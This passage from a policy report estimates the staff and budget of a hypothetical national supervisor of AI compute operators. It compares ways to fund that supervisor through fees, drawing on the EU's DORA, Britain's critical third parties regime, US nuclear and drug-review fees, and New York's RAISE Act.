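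An AI tool, however good, can only read the records it receives. If an operator leaves a job out of the log, someone still has to notice the extra electricity use and go to the right rack. AI tools would therefore reduce a supervisor's need for data analysts much more than its need for on-site engineers.

### An illustrative staff of 160

The plan below uses invented figures and assumes that the supervisor oversees 20 operators, four of them very large. The supervisor assigns a permanent team of 12 to each of those four. Four visiting teams of eight share the other 16 operators, so each team covers four and spends about three months a year on each, including preparation and follow-up.

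| Group | Staff |
|---|---|
| Permanent teams at four large operators | 48 |
| Four visiting teams for 16 smaller operators | 32 |
| Shared specialists in power measurement, model training, forensics and foreign company records | 20 |
| Trainees | 35 |
| Managers, lawyers and support staff | 25 |
| Total | 160 |

The number of trainees follows from the formula for bank examiners. Recruits would arrive with a profession, so the plan assumes two years of training instead of the OCC's six. It also assumes that 15 percent of the 100 qualified staff leave each year and that 10 percent of trainees quit each year:

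recruits per year = (100 × 0.15) / (1 − 0.10)² ≈ 18.5

people in training = 18.5 + (18.5 × 0.90) ≈ 35

The OCC expected to spend $1,203.5 million in fiscal 2026, with the equivalent of 2,767 full-time staff, or about $435,000 per person. That consists of $196,000 in pay, $91,000 in benefits, $12,000 in benefits for former staff, and $136,000 for everything else, such as travel, rent and technology. At that rate, the 160 people would cost about $70 million a year. BIS's enforcement unit costs a similar amount per position, about $408,000, so the figure is reasonable for an American agency of this kind.

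Now suppose half of the staff, 80 people, are engineers and other technical specialists who need higher pay. The next table assumes that their benefits rise in proportion to their pay and that other costs stay the same.

| Average pay of technical staff | Cost per technical employee | Total annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| $196,000 | $435,000 | $70 million |
| $300,000 | $588,000 | $82 million |
| $500,000 | $880,000 | $105 million |

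An average of $300,000 is close to the top of the OCC's scale, so Congress would probably have to give the supervisor more freedom to set pay than the OCC has. If the raise were paid as a British-style allowance that did not increase benefits, the total would be about $78 million instead of $82 million. An average of $500,000 would compete with many private packages but would be very hard to defend politically.

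Higher pay might cover much of its own cost by reducing turnover. If 30 percent of qualified staff left each year instead of 15, the supervisor would need about 70 trainees, and the total at the OCC's ordinary cost would rise from $70 million to $85 million. Paying technical staff $300,000 and keeping turnover at 15 percent would cost less, at $82 million. The comparison favors higher pay only if people leave because of pay, and some engineers would leave because they missed building things.

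Team size matters as much as pay. If the supervisor assigned 20 people instead of 12 to each of the four large operators, it would need about 203 staff and $88 million, even at the OCC's average salary. AI tools would change the budget less. If they replaced one analyst on each of the eight teams, the supervisor would need about 11 fewer people, counting trainees, and save just under $5 million a year.

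The OCC's figure for other costs is probably too low for this work. At that rate, the compute supervisor would have about $22 million a year for everything except staff. A secure cluster of 500 chips for repeating parts of customers' training runs would cost $25 million, assuming $50,000 per chip including servers and networking. The supervisor might rent a cluster from a national laboratory, but not from an operator it examined.

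Recruiting staff could take longer than securing funding. The plan calls for 80 technical staff, almost as many as AISI has, and AISI has unusual freedom to hire. AISI grew to about 250 employees in roughly two years, or about ten a month. At that pace, the supervisor would fill all its posts in 16 months. At the AI Office's pace of three a month, it would need more than four years. Slow hiring would do less harm if the supervisor began with the four largest operators and left the smaller ones until it had trained more teams.

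## Charging a small number of compute operators for their supervision

About a thousand institutions share the OCC's costs, but a few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, from a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds around 25 percent of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

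The table below compares the five companies' computing power in "H100 equivalents". One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The counts for every company except Google are Epoch AI's, from press coverage that longform.social reposted. Google's count and the percentages are calculated from those counts and the two shares above.

| Owner | H100 equivalents | Share of world total |
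|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | about 5.8 million | 29% |

The OCC's income is also concentrated, despite the number of banks it supervises. At 2026 rates, a bank with $3.5 trillion in assets, roughly the size of JPMorgan Chase's national bank, would pay about $192 million a year, or 18 percent of the assessments the OCC expected. Washington Mutual provided a smaller share of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue, 12 to 15 percent. But unlike a new compute supervisor, the OCC has hundreds of other banks to charge and a reserve of more than a year's spending.

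### When one operator pays 30 percent

Suppose a compute supervisor has a budget of $70 million, the illustrative cost of a staff of 160, and charges operators in proportion to the number of AI chips they have in the country. One operator has 3 million of the country's 10 million chips, so it pays $21 million. If it then moves some or all of its chips abroad, the effect depends on whether the law fixes the supervisor's total budget or the rate per chip.

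| Event | This operator pays | The others pay | Supervisor's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | $21.0 million | $49.0 million | $70 million |
| A third of its chips leave, fixed budget | $15.6 million | $54.4 million | $70 million |
| A third of its chips leave, fixed rate | $14.0 million | $49.0 million | $63 million |
| All its chips leave, fixed budget | nothing | $70.0 million | $70 million |
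| All its chips leave, fixed rate | nothing | $49.0 million | $49 million |

If an operator leaves, a supervisor that charges a fixed rate could lose $21 million, which pays for 48 of its 160 staff. Disbanding the 12-person team assigned to that operator would save only about $5.2 million. A fixed budget would protect the supervisor's income but raise the remaining operators' bills by 43 percent, and they would probably ask the legislature to shrink the supervisor.

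The charge itself would give the operator almost no reason to move. It comes to $7 per chip per year, while a chip with its share of servers and networking might cost $50,000 and use several hundred dollars of electricity a year. But an operator might well move, or threaten to move, to escape strict examinations. The supervisor's leaders would then have to consider how a harsh finding could affect their budget.

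The operator could also stay and dispute its bill. If it withheld payment for 18 months while a court heard the case, the supervisor would be short by $31.5 million, or 45 percent of a year's budget. The law could require operators to pay first and seek a refund later, but the supervisor would still need to keep some money in reserve for a refund in case it lost.

### Chips, power, revenue or examiner hours

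At a few dollars per chip, the charge does not have to exactly match the cost of supervising each operator. It matters more that the supervisor can verify what the charge is based on and that small operators can afford it.

| Basis | How the supervisor would measure it | How an operator could lower its bill | Who might pay too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips, weighted by speed | Inventories that examiners check | Leave chips off the list, dispute the weights or move chips abroad | Owners of idle chips |
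| Power capacity | Grid connections and meters | Generate power on site and leave it out of the declaration | Owners of inefficient chips or many ordinary servers |
| Revenue | Audited accounts | Book sales abroad or as another product | Companies that mainly rent chips to others |
| Examiner hours | The supervisor's timesheets | Withhold cooperation or press for shorter visits | Small operators |

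Installed chips are probably the best basis for the fee, because examiners have to count them anyway. Outsiders can only estimate the number. Epoch AI, for example, estimates the large companies' holdings of Nvidia chips partly from Nvidia's statements that four or five customers provided about half of its data center revenue. It then uses analysts' figures to divide that half among them. A supervisor could instead demand each operator's inventory.

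The charge would need to weight chips by their performance, since a flat charge per chip would be the same for an old, slow chip as for a new one. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, so the weights would have to compare different designs as well as different generations. Any single scale is open to dispute, because one chip can be faster than another at training but slower at answering users' requests. The supervisor should publish the weights in advance and change them on a fixed schedule, not in response to one operator's complaint.

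Power capacity is easier to verify than chip count but tracks computing power less closely. If fees were based on power, an operator whose chips do twice as much work per kilowatt as another's would pay half as much for the same computing power. This would favor operators with the newest chips, who are often the ones that most need examining. Power capacity is therefore more useful for checking the chip count than as the basis for the fee.

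A charge based on revenue would miss compute that a company uses itself. Meta has more than twice Oracle's computing power but uses much of it for its own products, so a charge on cloud sales would fall mainly on Oracle. Charging AI developers instead of the chips' owners would miss compute that others use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational supply at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Charging owners covers the rest too, and cloud companies can pass the cost on to customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

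Billing by the hour matches each operator's charge to the work it causes, but it is hard on small operators. In the illustrative plan, four very large operators each have a permanent team of 12 examiners, and 16 smaller ones each have a team of eight for three months a year. Suppose each examiner works 1,500 hours a year and the supervisor recovers its whole budget by billing those hours at $580 each. Suppose also that the four large operators each have 20 percent of the chips and the other 16 divide the rest equally.

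| Operator | Annual bill by chips | Annual bill by examiner hours |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four large operators | $13.9 million | $10.4 million |
| One of the 16 smaller operators | $870,000 | $1.74 million |

Hourly billing doubles a small operator's bill. It also charges the operator for each extra question an examiner asks, which would cause arguments during the visit. A compute supervisor could charge by the hour only for special examinations, as the OCC does. The OCC also lets a newcomer that has never filed a financial report pay a prorated share of the lowest tier. A new compute operator could similarly pay a small minimum until examiners have counted its chips.

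### How Europe charges cloud companies

The European Union already supervises some of the same companies, but its aim is to keep banks and insurers running when their technology fails. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities designate technology suppliers as "critical" and oversee them directly.

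The three authorities chose the first suppliers from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. According to EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a notice from the insurance authority, they considered how much the financial system relied on each supplier and how easily its customers could replace it. After giving suppliers a chance to object, the authorities named 19 in November 2025. PwC Legal's list of them includes the European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and data center owners such as Equinix.

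The European Banking Authority (EBA) is the lead overseer for each of the 19 suppliers, according to the ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). Joint examination teams, which the authorities set up by the end of 2025, carry out the oversight. Their members come from the EU authorities and national supervisors, so the EBA does not have to employ every specialist itself.

The lead overseer can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. It can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate with these inquiries, but it cannot order one to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the supplier. That would be drastic when many banks depend on it, so the threat is probably less useful than it looks.

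The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1505* (2024) sets the fees. The authorities estimate what oversight will cost in the coming year and divide the total in proportion to turnover:

fee = total estimated cost × (supplier's turnover ÷ turnover of all designated suppliers)

Turnover here means a supplier's revenue from technology services to financial firms in the EU two years earlier. Every supplier pays at least €50,000. The first group of 19 suppliers split the cost equally in its first year rather than by turnover. If oversight cost €6 million, each would pay about €316,000 under an equal split, while a supplier with 30 percent of the group's turnover would pay €1.8 million under the turnover formula.

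The regulation gives suppliers a good reason to report their turnover properly. If a supplier does not provide audited figures for its financial customers, the overseer counts its EU revenue from all customers. If it does not separate out its EU revenue either, the overseer counts its worldwide revenue. Suppose a cloud company earns €1 billion from European financial firms, €10 billion from all its European customers and €60 billion worldwide. Withholding the figures could multiply the turnover used in the formula by 10 or 60. A compute supervisor could copy this rule for an operator that would not provide an inventory, charging it as if all its electricity went to the newest chips.

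Because the fee depends on where the customers are, a supplier cannot reduce it by moving servers out of Europe. Examining those servers may be harder. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the list includes some suppliers' EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A compute supervisor could likewise find it easier to charge for chips abroad than to inspect them.

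The sums have been small so far. EBA's *Annual Accounts 2025* (2026) record €1,867,948 in DORA fees for 2025, an average of about €98,000 for each of the 19 suppliers. The EBA bills suppliers on behalf of all three authorities and passes on the others' shares, so a supplier's total bill may have been larger. For 2026, EBA's *Budget 2026 (adopted)* (2025) expects €6.45 million in fees, including those for its work on crypto-assets and derivatives. These fees make up 10 percent of its revenue, and most of the rest comes from national authorities and the EU budget. If Google or Microsoft refused to pay, the EBA would face a legal dispute, but it could still fund its work.

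The EBA (2025) planned for 263 staff in 2026, 38 of them for the added duties. That is few for DORA, crypto-assets and derivatives together, even with help from national supervisors. The examination teams are also too new for anyone to judge their findings. The European arrangement is therefore better evidence about how to divide the cost of supervision than about whether relying on fees from a few firms makes a supervisor lenient.

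AI developers may join the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris in December 2026 said specialist developers would probably meet the criteria in the future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in coming under it. A supplier can request designation by paying €50,000, which it does not get back if the authorities refuse. A developer might find that worthwhile if official oversight reassured banks considering its models.

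### Britain's critical third parties

The British Treasury began designating "critical third parties" in July 2026 with the local or regional businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority jointly oversee these companies, but examine only the specific services on which the financial system depends.

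In Britain the Treasury decides which companies to include, while in the EU the overseers decide. The British approach would suit a compute supervisor funded by fees, because the supervisor could not drop a difficult operator or add one for its fees. A fixed budget also reduces the temptation to add operators, since each new payer lowers the others' bills without raising the supervisor's income.

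The Bank of England's fees for clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, are a closer match for a compute levy because very few firms pay them and the supervisory work is technical. Clearing houses in the top category face a charge of £3.92 million for 2026/27, including £0.58 million toward a new rulebook, according to PostTrade 360's *UK CCP, CSD supervisory fees rise for 2026/27*. The Bank expects about £18 million of its £1,289 million in levies and fees to come from market infrastructure as a whole. As at the EBA, the few large payers in this group supply only a small part of the Bank's income.

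The Bank used to pay for this supervision by investing deposits on which it paid financial institutions no interest. Under that scheme, no clearing house received a bill that it could link to a supervisory finding. But the income depended on interest rates rather than the cost of supervision. The Bank now directly charges the firms it supervises.

### Nuclear and drug-review fees

Congress sets the annual budget of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. The commission then recovers most of that money through fees on the companies it regulates and passes the fees to the Treasury. Each of the country's roughly 94 operating reactors owes the same annual fee, a little over $5 million in recent years, and the commission bills by the hour for licence reviews and many inspections.

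These fees have caused some of the problems in the 30 percent example. When reactors closed in the 2010s, the remaining ones had to cover costs that did not fall as quickly. The industry complained, and a 2019 law capped the annual fee at its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. Hourly bills also burdened newcomers, and a 2024 law cut the hourly rate by about half for companies applying to build advanced reactors.

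There seems to be no good test of whether nuclear fees have changed safety decisions, but a case from Ohio is informative. In late 2001, the commission's staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor and wanted it shut down for inspection by the end of the year, but they let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

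A reactor's operator owes the annual fee whether or not the reactor is running, so an early shutdown would have cost the commission nothing. Its staff were lenient because they were concerned about the company's finances, not the commission's. Officials at a compute supervisor could have the same concern about halting a customer's expensive training run, however the supervisor was funded.

The evidence is better for drug-review fees. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications. In fiscal 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, most of it due whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. It negotiates new terms with the industry every five years before Congress renews the program.

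The money paid for more reviewers, and decisions came sooner. The GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.1 percent of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5 percent of those approved in the next eight years, a small difference that could be due to chance.

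The deadlines may have affected quality even so. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a serious warning. The FDA disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a larger analysis in 2012. The obvious explanation is that reviewers rushed, but difficult applications might also take longest and so end up close to the deadline, which would explain part of the pattern.

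Faster decisions also had large benefits. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs under the program had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

The fees seem to have changed the FDA's decisions mainly through the deadlines that came with them. An agency can collect fees without bargaining over how it does its work, and a compute supervisor should avoid such bargaining. Operators would reasonably want a time limit on approving new clusters. If the supervisor granted one, it should be able to extend a review without losing money when an operator's records were inconsistent.

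### New York's charge on AI developers

New York has passed a law that comes close to imposing a supervisory fee for AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The office reports to the department's superintendent and can write rules to carry out the act, according to the definition quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the office will also receive reports of serious safety incidents from developers and the public.

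Large frontier developers will apparently have to file disclosure statements and pay "pro rata assessments" that fund the office's operations, according to an encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. These developers are, roughly, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The arrangement is a natural one because the department already charges banks and insurers for their supervision. An encyclopedia is weaker evidence of the requirement than the statute's wording would be.

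The group of payers will be very small, perhaps fewer than ten companies, and its size depends on the compute threshold. If developers can make leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations, a new company might never have to pay, and the others would cover its share.

The state's attorney general, not the office, takes violators to court, where penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. So an office that depends on a few developers for its budget does not make the final decision on whether to punish them. However, the attorney general will probably rely on the office to notice violations. The RAISE Act covers developers and their models, not the data centers that a compute supervisor would examine.

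### Safeguards for a compute levy

The simplest protection is a compulsory charge with no choice of supervisor. If every operator above a certain size needed a licence from one national body, none could threaten to switch to a more lenient agency, as banks can by changing charters. Operators could still move chips abroad. The law could reduce that threat by basing the charge on all the chips that a company and its affiliates control anywhere, or at least on those that serve domestic customers. Supervisors could also cooperate across borders, as EU and British authorities agreed to do for technology suppliers in January 2026, according to Business Quarter.

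A multi-year budget formula would keep operators from bargaining over the supervisor's budget every year. The hard part is choosing what the formula follows. The number of AI chips is growing so fast that a budget tied to it could soon be far too large, while a fixed sum could soon be too small. It would be better to follow the number of teams the supervisor needs. With the illustrative figures:

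budget = $34.8 million + $5.2 million × (very large operators) + $0.87 million × (smaller operators)

With four very large operators and 16 smaller ones, the budget would be about $70 million. The first term pays for trainees, managers and shared specialists. If an operator left, the budget would fall only by about the cost of its team. The legislature would need to review the amounts every few years, because AI tools or new measuring equipment could change how large a team each operator requires.

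A reserve protects against a sudden loss of income, such as one caused by the 18-month dispute in the earlier example. Half a year's spending, or $35 million, would cover that dispute with a little left over. The money would have to come from the Treasury at first, perhaps as a loan. The reserve also needs an upper limit, to avoid a surplus like the OCC's. The EU's fee regulation requires the authorities to avoid both a deficit and a significant surplus, a rule that is safer for them than for an agency with no other income.

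A tax agency could send the bills and pursue late payers, so that the people who decide findings would not have to negotiate bills with the operators they examine. The EBA, by contrast, both oversees the suppliers and bills them, although it keeps their fees in a separate bank account. Separate collection would do little unless the supervisor received its full budget even when an operator failed to pay. If the tax agency passed on only what it had collected, the supervisor's leaders would still worry about losing the largest operator.

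The supervisor therefore needs a standing law under which the Treasury makes up any shortfall. Drug-review law guards against the opposite danger, that Congress will use fees as an excuse to withdraw public money. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a set level. This protects taxpayer support, but a cut by Congress could cost the agency both sources of income at once. An automatic guarantee would be safer for a compute supervisor.

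Operators also need protection, because a body that can bill 20 companies for whatever it spends has little reason to economize. Britain limits what the Bank of England can charge some payment companies, and the UK government's *Recognised payment systems and digital settlement asset service providers fee regime consultation* asks what the new cap should be. A cap set by an outside body can prevent overcharging, but if it is too low, it can leave the supervisor short of money.

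Published accounts let outsiders see whether fees match costs and whether the supervisor has favored one operator. The FCA's *CP25/33* describes an annual cycle. In November the FCA consults on how it will charge fees, in spring it consults on the rates, and in July it publishes its final decisions before sending the invoices. If a compute supervisor also published each operator's bill, it would reveal how many chips the operator had. At a rate of $7 per chip, for example, a bill of $21 million would mean 3 million chips. The FCA, with its tens of thousands of firms, seldom faces this problem. The compute supervisor could publish its total costs, its rates and any waivers, and give the individual bills to an independent auditor.

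### The case for general taxation

Paying for the supervisor from general taxes would avoid most of these complications. The supervisor would not have to assess chips for billing or handle disputes over bills, and no operator's departure could cut its budget. The public would also benefit most, since the supervisor would exist to prevent harm to people who have no dealings with compute operators. At $70 million a year, it would account for about 0.001 percent of federal spending.

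The best example in favor of tax funding is Britain's AI Security Institute, which has hired successfully. In the United States, by contrast, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has little money and the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few enforcement staff. Tax funding can clearly support a strong agency when the government wants one, but it offers little protection when the government loses interest or operators lobby for a smaller budget.

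Another argument for fees is fairness, since some of the operators are among the richest companies in the world and their business creates the need for supervision. But the government can charge them without making the supervisor depend on them for funding. Operators could pay the levy to the Treasury, as large bank holding companies do for Federal Reserve supervision, and the supervisor could receive a fixed budget for five years at a time.

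If the government preferred to give the levy directly to the supervisor, it could cap each operator's contribution. With a cap of 15 percent of the budget and the ownership shares in the first table, Google and Microsoft would both pay less than their full shares. General taxes would cover the difference, about 12 percent of the budget, or $8.4 million a year. If Congress later stopped paying its part, the supervisor would lose about an eighth of its income instead of all of it.
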